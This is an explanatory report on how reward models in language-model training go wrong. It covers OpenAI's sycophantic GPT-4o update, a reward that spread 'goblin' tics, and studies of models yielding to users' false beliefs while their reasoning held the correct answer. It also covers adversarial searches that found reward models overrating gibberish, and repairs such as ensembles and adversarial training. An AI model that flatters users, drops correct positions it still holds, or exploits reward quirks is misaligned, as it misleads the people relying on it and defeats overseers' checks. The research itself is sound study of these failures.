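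According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains model updates using reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI doesn't say how it turned clicks into a reward. But reinforcement learning has to score new responses that no user has seen, so OpenAI presumably trained a model to predict the clicks, which would make this signal a learned objective.

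Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal subtracts 1 point for flattery and the click signal adds 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the net reward for flattery is -0.4. A change that shifts the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 raises it to -0.1, which still discourages flattery. A second change of the same size raises it to +0.2, and the policy learns to flatter, although both signals score flattery as before.

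OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy either. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users.

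The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI's trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained this model to earn those clicks.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

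OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post about the episode, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. If that is right, this was mostly rater error, since users liked the answers when they rated them. The behaviour also appeared across many kinds of conversation, and OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time before the update. All of this fits a systematic bias.

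OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the click signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery the clicks caused.

### A reward that favoured goblins

The second case did less harm, and there is better evidence for it. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

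Mentions of "goblin" had a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where most of it came from. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Its responses had about 78 times as many mentions on average as other ChatGPT responses. The instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language, which explains part of the gap. OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit, because the word seemed to become more common with each release.

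It then compared training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This is weaker evidence than a paired test, because a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and this reward was meant to favour playfulness.

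OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but the habit also appeared without them. Mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which responses written during reinforcement learning can end up in the data for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. The model then produces the tic more often. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

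OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Goblin mentions dropped after the retirement, but this reveals little about the other two fixes, since the Nerdy personality produced two thirds of the mentions and retiring it should have removed about that many. GPT-5.5 is more informative because OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. It still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to an instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as a ban on mentioning a list of creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

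Three of the four tests point to the goblins being a systematic bias, although they are odd and specific enough to look a little like an adversarial input. The text is readable, and a rater who saw one goblin would probably let it pass (OpenAI calls a single one harmless, even charming). The higher scores appeared across most datasets and the habit extended to several creatures, so it didn't depend on one exact string. The models presumably also used such metaphors occasionally before any reward encouraged them.

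The comparison with other scorers is less clear. One reward stood out in OpenAI's audit, which suggests a quirk of that reward. But the other rewards measured different things, so they can't show whether a second reward model trained to judge nerdiness would share the quirk. The closest parallel is the keyword "AI", which Hahm and colleagues planted in their experiment. It was just as specific and spread just as easily.

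This case also shows a limit of scoring responses one at a time. A goblin joke becomes a problem when it is repeated thousands of times, but a rater comparing two answers can't see how often it has appeared elsewhere.

### How often current models give way

Outside researchers can't inspect the rewards, but they can measure the behaviour. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had an AI system play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with a model for up to 25 turns and adapted each argument to the model's last reply. In 100 conversations per model the user believed something false, and in another 100 the user relied on a stereotype. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model ended up asserting the user's claim as its own view:

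| Model | False belief, 5 turns | False belief, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false-belief figures include a few conversations (2% to 8%) in which the model didn't start with the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own results. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

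*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. The study tested eight models with reasoning switched off, using a scripted user who pushed a wrong answer three times. On well-known or easily checked facts, the models adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations. The two studies used different questions and applied different pressure. When Tang and colleagues replaced their adaptive user with fixed scripts, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in within five turns 20% of the time instead of 50%.

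The studies also found different effects for emotional appeals. Tang and colleagues found that a model's position weakened on 44.3% of the turns that used one, compared with 21.6% for plain disagreement. In the scripted study, emotional appeals worked slightly less well than simply repeating the wrong answer. The scripted result is better evidence of the wording's effect, because the user pushed the same answer in the same words and only the framing changed. Tang and colleagues' simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when a model's position was already weakening.

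A model that doesn't know the answer may reasonably take a confident user's word for it, so giving way isn't always flattery. On hard logic puzzles, the eight models adopted the user's wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve, but in only 3.5% when they could reliably solve the puzzle. When rerun with maximum reasoning, two of the models solved nearly all of these puzzles and never adopted the user's wrong answer.

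Some of SPINE's results are harder to excuse this way. When a model gave in and Tang and colleagues could read its reasoning, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases. In one conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply left the note out.

When users sought approval for a personal choice, the eight models endorsed it 77.0% of the time, with individual models ranging from 38.6% to 99.5%. These questions have no answer key, so the figures don't measure how many endorsements were mistaken. The large differences between models suggest that developers' training choices matter, but they don't identify which choices.

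### When sycophancy appears in training

Some open models come with copies saved after each stage of training, usually pretraining on a large body of text, supervised fine-tuning, and then training on comparisons between responses. If raters' preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, it should increase sharply during the comparison stage.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that the comparison stage did not consistently increase sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on each of three small models. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after the comparison stage. That stage raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase after fine-tuning was in how often OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions, which rose by 11.7 points.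 It came from a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers rather than answers that people liked.

However, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement in the same 7B OLMo 3 model more than doubled at the comparison stage. Both results could be right, because the tests differ. The study also suggests how comparisons can pass on sycophancy that no rater asked for. In some comparison data, one language model writes the preferred responses and another writes the rejected ones. Across 15 training runs, the trained model became more sycophantic when the model that wrote the preferred responses was more sycophantic relative to the model that wrote the rejected ones.

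*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that part of the disagreement in this research comes from failing to separate being swayed by a claim placed alongside the question from dropping an answer when the user objects. In tests of 13 versions of models from five families, every model was swayed by such claims, even straight after pretraining. Pretrained models seldom dropped an answer when the user merely doubted it, but every later version did so more often, including those that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. Training on comparisons then made this less common in the Tülu 3 family, while in OLMo 2 it became more common at every stage.

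So a learned objective can't be the only cause of sycophancy in released models, but these studies don't rule it out as one cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues' three models were trained on comparisons with DPO or a similar method, without a separate reward model, so they can't show what a strongly weighted reward like OpenAI's click signal would do. Much of their fine-tuning data also came from larger commercial models that had already had preference training, so they could have learned sycophancy by imitating models that got it from another company's reward model. The goblins seem to have spread among OpenAI's models in much the same way.

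### Overconfidence varies more

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% in its answers but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 estimated its chances of being right almost accurately on the clean items and was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found even larger differences among 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 understated its chances on all four types of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite badly overstated its chances overall. They scored the models by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% gets 0.1875. Opus scored 0.103 and Flash-Lite 0.367. Overconfidence is evidently not an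 unavoidable result of how developers now train models.

An overconfident model can also have some sense of which problems it can solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving open mathematical conjectures before it attempted them. When a conjecture it went on to resolve was paired with one it didn't, the resolved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. A reward for sounding confident could raise all of a model's estimates and leave much of this ranking intact.

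Reward models' preference for direct answers over hedged ones is a plausible cause of overconfidence, but no one has traced the overconfidence of these commercial models to it. The open models studied by Yao and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. After all stages of training, each model's typical probability for its own answer was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above its accuracy. In the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 families, however, this probability had already begun to rise during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on comparisons. Imitating example answers that rarely hedge might be enough to raise it.

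### Which failures come to light

All the failures above are, or could be, systematic biases. Developers are likely to catch adversarial inputs before release, so this pattern doesn't show that training rarely produces them. A tester will immediately notice a page of broken code and repeated fragments, and the developer can fix the problem without telling anyone. The public knows about the odd summaries from early training runs only because researchers studying overoptimization published them.

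Suppose 40 training runs end in gibberish and another 40 in flattery. If checks before release catch 99% of the gibberish and half of the flattery, on average 0.4 models that produce gibberish and 20 that flatter will be released. Flattery would then be 50 times as common as gibberish in released models, even though the two were equally common in training.

Heavy use makes up for some of this. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them received just one response a week, a gibberish string that appeared once in a million responses would reach about 500 people every week. It would be hard to miss, because some of them would surely post it online. A string that appeared only in response to a rare kind of prompt, or that users dismissed as a glitch, could still go unnoticed.

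Biases that raters, developers and users all share are even harder to notice. Both of OpenAI's cases stood out from what people were used to. GPT-4o changed within days, so people could compare it with the version they had used the week before. "Goblin" is an unusual word that is easy to count, but OpenAI first counted it only because one researcher happened to notice it. A bias would be harder to spot if raters and testers preferred explanations that name a single clear cause, even when the true causes are several and messy. If every version of every model gave such explanations, no version would look strange next to another, and nobody would have a reason to investigate.

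The documented cases are also few. One company wrote both accounts, decided what to include, and didn't release the rewards or the training data for others to check.

The incidents show that a systematic bias can pass a large developer's full release process, and that users' approval can be the reason it passes. They can't show which failure is more common during training. The gaps in the record matter less for judging which failures reach users. Users never see the gibberish that a developer catches before release, but they do encounter biases that nobody has noticed, so systematic biases probably make up an even larger share of the failures users encounter than the known cases suggest.

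## Repairs for adversarial inputs

Trying a repair can also help show what was wrong. Averaging several reward models removes only the errors the models don't share, and asking raters for fresh labels removes only the errors raters notice. An error that remains after one of these repairs is probably of a kind that the repair doesn't remove.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several separately trained reward models and combines the results. The simplest rule takes the mean. A more cautious rule takes the minimum, so that a response scores well only if every model scores it well. Another takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement, usually the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose three models score the Mont Blanc answers like this:

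| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line correct answer | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Padded wrong answer | 17 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 17 | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| Nonsense string | 40 | −3 | −5 | 10.7 | −5 | −10.1 |

Model 1 alone would rank the string first. All three rules rank it last because the other two models don't have model 1's quirk. But all three also rank the padded answer first, since every model overrates it. Adding more models with the same bias toward length would not change this ranking.

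The rules give different results when the quirk is larger. If model 1 gave the string 60, the string's mean score would rise to 17.3, enough to beat the padded answer under the mean rule. Its minimum would still be −5, and the disagreement penalty would lower its score further, to −12.8. But these two more cautious rules can also mark down good but unusual answers. One with scores of 18, 18 and 12 beats the one-line answer on the mean but loses to it under both of them.

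Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be on a common scale, which the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't provide. One model's scores for a prompt could all be 50 points below the others', in which case the minimum would always be that model's score and the other models would have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a term to the fitting that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores toward zero.

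### How different the members have to be

Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to know which differences between reward models make an ensemble useful. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

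The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 Reddit summaries or chat replies, they chose differently more than half the time. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed nearly all of this disagreement.

Ensembles of five reward models worked better than single ones, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. With the largest models, best-of-n selection on Reddit summaries beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time using a single reward model, 87.3% using an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% using one whose members differed in pretraining. Selection with the last ensemble therefore lost about a third less often than selection with a single model. The judge in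 these comparisons was a larger reward model fitted to the same data, which might share the smaller models' errors. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, also rated the ensembles above single models.

So part of the error came from chance differences between individual networks, many of which arise in pretraining, before the networks have seen any comparisons. In one example from Eisenstein and colleagues, a single model, but not the ensemble, gave a high rating to a readable reply that had nothing to do with the question. An ensemble tests whether an error is specific to one model, regardless of whether the output looks strange.

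Reinforcement learning was a harder test because it moved the policies much further than best-of-n did. The larger reward model's scores sometimes fell while the training objective kept improving. This happened most with single reward models and least with pretraining ensembles, where it occurred only with the smallest members. PaLM 2's ratings showed more of this decline than the larger reward model's scores did, as one would expect if the larger model shared some of the errors of the reward models used in training.

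Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the trained policies' outputs with the original data and found five patterns that the pretraining ensemble had not prevented. In the chat data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

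All five are systematic biases, and the lists show that a bias can survive averaging even when some members of the ensemble don't share it. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies against each member separately, and only three of the five reached the same high rate of lists as the policy trained on the mean. If three models give a list an extra point and two give it none, the mean still gives it an extra 0.6, because no model penalizes the list to offset the others.

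Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) had been more hopeful about ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Part of the difference may be that their experiments used a gold model in place of human raters, so there were no rater mistakes for all the members of an ensemble to learn. The human comparisons that Eisenstein and colleagues used could contain such mistakes.

### Later ensembles

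Pretraining five language models takes a lot of compute, and later work has mostly looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that some researchers attach several scoring heads to one shared network, while others train a small set of extra weights for each member (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). The LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better in a direct comparison. A third approach averages the weights of several reward models into one, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single model. But members built on one pretrained network share its quirks, so these methods lose some of the diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

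Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much sharing matters. If each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J )

As the panel grows, the first term shrinks and the second approaches ρσ². When Afrin and Shihab measured real panels, four judges reduced the variance about as much as 1.5 independent judges would have. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent ones. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because they measured errors against one further AI judge, whose own random mistakes look like an error shared by everyone on the panel.

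In a second test, five judges chose among 32 attempted solutions to each of 120 school maths problems, and an answer key determined which solutions were correct. Compared with single judges, the panel overstated the quality of its choices much less and chose correct solutions slightly more often, by 2.8 percentage points. Still, choosing by the judges' mean score found a correct solution for only 10.0% of the problems, although 36.7% had at least one. None of the more elaborate rules, including taking the minimum score and penalising disagreement, was reliably better than the mean. The small model that wrote the solutions got only 3% of them right, so these results rest on few successes.

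Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores can reveal an error that all the judges share. If three judges each score an answer at 17, the scores look the same whether the answer deserves 17 or all three judges are 5 points too generous. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the panel, such as an answer key.

### Training on the failures a search finds

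Combining reward models in an ensemble is meant to limit the effect of each model's quirks without removing them. Adversarial training aims to remove them by finding responses that a reward model scores too highly and adding them to its training data as bad examples. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* presents a version of this method called Adv-RM.

It starts with the attack mentioned earlier, which looks for readable responses that one reward model, the target, scores high and a second one scores low. The attacker's response must first score above the average ordinary answer according to the target. If it does, the attacker earns

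target's score − λ · second model's score

with λ around 10 and both scores standardized, so that 0 is an average score and 1 is one standard deviation above it. With λ = 10, a response that the target scores at 1 and the second model at −3 earns 31 points.

The researchers attacked three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, and asked four people to judge 50 pairs per method without knowing where the responses came from. An attack succeeded if people preferred the other response in the pair while the target preferred the attacker's:

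| Reward model | Successful attacks | What it overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | Replies that just repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | Replies without punctuation |

For comparison, the researchers trained a policy in the ordinary way for three times as many steps as gave the best results. Its responses succeeded as attacks only 18% to 24% of the time, so even this excessive training mostly didn't find what the deliberate search found. In a simulated version of the experiment, such a policy often still wrote good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

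The attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, and those involving the Skywork model transferred only weakly. This is consistent with errors specific to one network, but the method partly guarantees the result, since it rewards the attacker for finding responses that another reward model scores low. Not all of these errors are narrow. Overrating replies without punctuation is as easy to describe as overrating long replies, and could happen on any prompt. Disagreement between reward models identifies errors specific to one model, whether they are narrow or broad.

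To repair a reward model, the researchers paired each adversarial answer with an above-average ordinary answer to the same prompt and labelled the ordinary one the winner, without any human rating. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. They tested this repair only on reward models with 8 billion parameters, not on the three larger ones in the table.

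Policies trained against the repaired models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models. In the simulated experiment, however, the best policy reached during training was only slightly better than before, so the repair mainly postponed the decline. It also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

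Training stayed stable for longer, which shows that errors specific to one model had caused some of the damage. The attack's failure shows less, because a different search could still succeed. Zhang and colleagues propose training on their gibberish in the same way, but they haven't tried it.

Adv-RM can't find a bias that both reward models share. If both score a padded answer at 2, the attacker gets a reward of 2 − 20 = −18 for writing it, so training teaches the attacker to avoid padding. The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss bad responses that all the reward models overrate. Adv-RM could also teach the target a new mistake, because the automatic label assumes that the second model is right. For the largest reward model in the table, people did not confirm that assumption in about a fifth of cases.

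Disagreement also predicts quality poorly among ordinary answers. In the simulated experiment, its correlation with quality was −0.05 for responses from the starting policy and −0.70 for those from the attacker. Penalizing disagreement throughout training therefore adds mostly noise until the policy starts producing strange responses, which may be why such penalties rarely beat the plain mean.

### Fresh labels on the policy's own outputs

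Developers can also repair the reward model by sampling responses from the current policy, having raters compare them and refitting the model with the new comparisons. They then resume training the policy. The new reward model will have its own errors, so they repeat the process.

Refitting the reward model on new comparisons fixes nonsense inputs almost automatically. The policy's search finds the reward model's worst error, and raters can see that it is wrong. Each comparison changes the reward model in proportion to the gap between the choice it predicted and the choice the rater made. If the model scores a nonsense string 25 points above the correct answer, it predicts that practically every rater will choose the string. When they all choose the correct answer, the gap is nearly as large as it can be, so refitting sharply lowers the string's score.

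The adversarial string has to be among the responses that raters read, so it helps to show them the highest-scoring responses as well as a random sample. Developers could also pick responses on which several reward models disagree, but Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier experiment in which this method did no better than random choice.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the loop with a simulated rater. Overoptimization shrank each round as the reward models came closer to the rater's judgments, but the gains leveled off after about three rounds and some overoptimization always remained. Restarting the policy from the base model each round was the most robust choice, because the new policy doesn't inherit exploits learned against earlier reward models.

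Even accurate labels don't guarantee that the loop helps. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe how a policy's outputs can steer the next reward model in the wrong direction. In their simplest neural-network experiment, a policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space where one spot had the highest true value. A small network learned to predict the values from only the 50 most recent samples. The policy first moved toward the best spot and then drifted away from it. The drift was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true values. Labeling errors did not cause it, because the labels came from an exact formula.

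One remedy uses the change in the reward model between rounds. If fresh labels have just lowered the model's scores for a certain kind of response, it was probably overrating that kind, and the policy's training should discount the reward for it. In a test with a small Llama model, an AI judge preferred the corrected policy to the standard one in 54.6% of the comparisons that weren't ties, though nearly half of all comparisons were ties. The figure was 63.2% when the correction used the source of the labels directly, but a reward model is supposed to make that access unnecessary.

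### Limits on how far the policy moves

The KL penalty and early stopping limit how far the policy can move, and so which of the reward model's errors it can reach, but they don't correct those errors. As in the worked example, that can be enough to keep out a string that the reference model almost never writes. But the string keeps its high score, so a later run with a weaker penalty could still find it. The same limits also restrict useful changes. *PIRA* (2025) notes that such constraints often leave some of the policy's potential unused, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that developers want the policy to move away from the reference model wherever the reward is trustworthy. Early stopping also requires knowing when to stop. In the Adv-RM experiments, ordinary training gave its best results after about 50 steps in one set-up and 80 in the other, but the reward model's score kept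 rising, so it could not have revealed either point.

### The same repairs against a systematic bias

An ensemble does not reduce a bias that its members share equally. If they share it unequally, the ensemble can weaken it. In the sycophancy runs, for example, averaging several reward models undid about half of the increase in sycophancy. Further optimization can then cancel the gain. For normally distributed errors, Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on how much best-of-n overrates the response it picks grows with the square root of (error variance × log n). Four judges that are equivalent to 1.5 independent judges therefore have the same limit when choosing among 181 responses as a single judge has when choosing among 32.

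Adversarial training based on disagreement should also leave a shared bias unchanged, for the same reason as in the padded answer example. The simulated Adv-RM experiment doesn't quite fit this prediction, because policies trained against the repaired reward models showed little of the usual growth in length. Perhaps the two reward models differed in how much they favoured length, or many of the attacks happened to be long. In either case, a repair for quirks could reduce a bias by luck, but a developer couldn't count on it.

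A KL penalty slows a systematic bias but does not stop it. In the worked example, padding became more common even under penalties that kept the adversarial string out of the outputs.

Fresh labels can do the most good or the most harm, depending on who supplies them. In the Mont Blanc example, new comparisons from raters who hadn't checked the physics would reduce the padded answer's lead from 2 points to 1.5, and further rounds would not reduce it any more. If the new raters liked padding more than the old ones did and put that answer 3 points ahead, the same procedure would make the bias worse.

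The policy can also change what the raters approve of. Fresh labels on the convincing wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment would often have told the next reward model that they were good. (Whether raters can keep recognizing bad outputs as systems get stronger is a matter of dispute.)

A milder problem arises even with careful raters. Once a policy pads every answer, raters comparing its outputs see no short answers, so they can't indicate that they would prefer one. Mixing in responses from the reference model would bring shorter answers back into the comparisons.

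OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users probably came close to the harmful case. Users' clicks were new labels on a released model's outputs. Users liked being flattered, though they would have rejected a page of gibberish.

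## Repairs for systematic biases

A developer who finds a systematic bias in a reward model first needs to know whether the raters share it. When people compared answers that differed mainly in jargon, they usually chose the plainer one, while reward models had almost no preference. In a case like that, the raters don't share the bias, so the developer can correct the data or the reward model without asking them to judge better.

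If the raters themselves are biased, more labels won't help. Suppose they choose padded answers 60% of the time, although padding makes answers no better. A reward model fitted to 1,000 such comparisons would give padding an advantage of 0.41 points, with a standard error of about 0.06. With 100,000 comparisons, the advantage would still be 0.41, but the standard error would fall to about 0.006. The extra labels only make the estimate of the raters' bias more precise, so the raters' judgments have to improve.

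### Training on pairs that target the feature

If a reward model has learned to score jargon highly, the obvious remedy is to train it on comparisons in which the response with jargon loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither response had much jargon, had GPT-4o add jargon to the losing response, and kept that response labeled as the loser. They did the same for the other four features they had tested, then fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of the new pairs and ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

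The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

Lists and flattery got worse because they hadn't needed this correction. The reward models already chose lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers slightly less often. Training on pairs in which the flattering answer always loses pushed the models further from the human raters. (Whether those raters ought to like flattery is another matter.)

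The labels make this kind of overcorrection likely. If two answers differ only in jargon and the plain one always wins, no finite penalty for jargon fits the Bradley-Terry formula best. A larger penalty always fits slightly better, so the size of the correction depends on when training stops. People chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.3 points. To teach that penalty, a developer would have to label the version with more jargon as the winner in about a fifth of the pairs. For a feature that should make no difference, each version should win half the time.

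Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs also differ in more than the target feature, because the response that received the jargon had already lost on other grounds. Suppose the winner led by 3 points and the added jargon is worth 2. The lead shrinks to 1, and training can widen it again either by lowering the value of jargon or by raising the value of whatever else made the winner better. Pairs made from two versions of a single response would isolate the effect of jargon, but they wouldn't reinforce that content matters more.

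Another option is to rebalance the existing comparisons so that longer answers no longer win more often. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, when Singhal and colleagues tried this, the reward model's accuracy on one dataset fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. When another team repeated the experiment on the same data, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But if a reward model has learned little besides length, rebalancing will leave it with little basis for choosing between answers.

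### Subtracting a penalty

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and adjust its output:

corrected score = score − λ · length

λ sets how many points are subtracted for each extra word or token. This penalty needs no new training data and works with any reward model. But λ is hard to choose, and the natural method, estimating it from a large set of scored answers, can give a badly wrong value.

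Suppose history questions get answers of about 600 words that score 20, trivia questions get answers of about 50 words that score 10, and length makes no difference to the score among answers to the same question. Across the whole set, the score still rises by 10 points over 550 words, or 1.8 points per 100 words. A developer who subtracts that slope will introduce a length bias that the reward model didn't have before, because a history answer will now score 1.8 points lower than an equally good answer that is 100 words shorter.

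Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method by Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the four newer reward models had mildly favoured longer answers to the same prompt, and after the correction all four favoured shorter ones. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both choose between answers to the same prompt, so the same-prompt correlation is the one that affects a policy. On school maths problems, the correction reduced one reward model's best-of-n accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

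The method did better in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, where policies trained on the corrected scores won roughly 7 to 9.5 percentage points more often in comparisons that adjust for length. Lamparth and colleagues also used one standard setting throughout, and tuning it for each reward model might have helped.

### Removing a direction from the network

Word count is a crude measure of padding. A reward model's internal representations may contain a better measure, and Fein and colleagues developed a repair that uses it.

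When a reward model has read a prompt and a response, its last layer holds a list of several thousand numbers, written h, from which the model computes the score. Fein and colleagues recorded h for many padded answers and for short answers to the same questions, and averaged each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that roughly represents padding. They then removed that direction from every response's h before the model computed the score:

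h′ = h − α (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far h extends along the padding direction. With α = 1, the formula removes this component entirely, so two answers whose lists differ only along p get the same h′ and the same score. Smaller values of α remove only part of the component.

In the usual design, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w. The corrected score is then

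r′ = r − α (p · h)(w · p)

This is also a penalty, but both the measurement of padding (p · h) and the penalty per unit (w · p) come from the network. If the reward model marks answers down for padding, w · p is negative and the formula raises their scores. The same operation can therefore correct a bias in either direction, which is useful because older reward models scored padded answers too high and newer ones scored them too low.

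The repair worked on both a bias towards long answers and a bias against them. For the old DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For the Skywork Llama model, which had marked down long correct answers, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. The direction used in the repair came entirely from school maths answers, so its effect on RewardBench 2 shows that it carried over to other subjects.

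The benefits for best-of-n were smaller. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% after the repair. In Lamparth and colleagues' results, all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points, while the other four models hardly changed. On AlpacaEval prompts, four of the five models picked better answers after the repair, but AllenAI's model picked worse ones, which won only 46.2% of comparisons with its old choices.

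The method also reduced the bias against hedging. Fein and colleagues built the direction from pairs of answers that were identical except that one began by admitting uncertainty. Removing this direction made all five models more tolerant of hedged answers. The models still preferred the direct version on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, but preferred the hedged version on questions they got wrong. They evidently had some information about their own reliability that the bias had kept from affecting their preferences.

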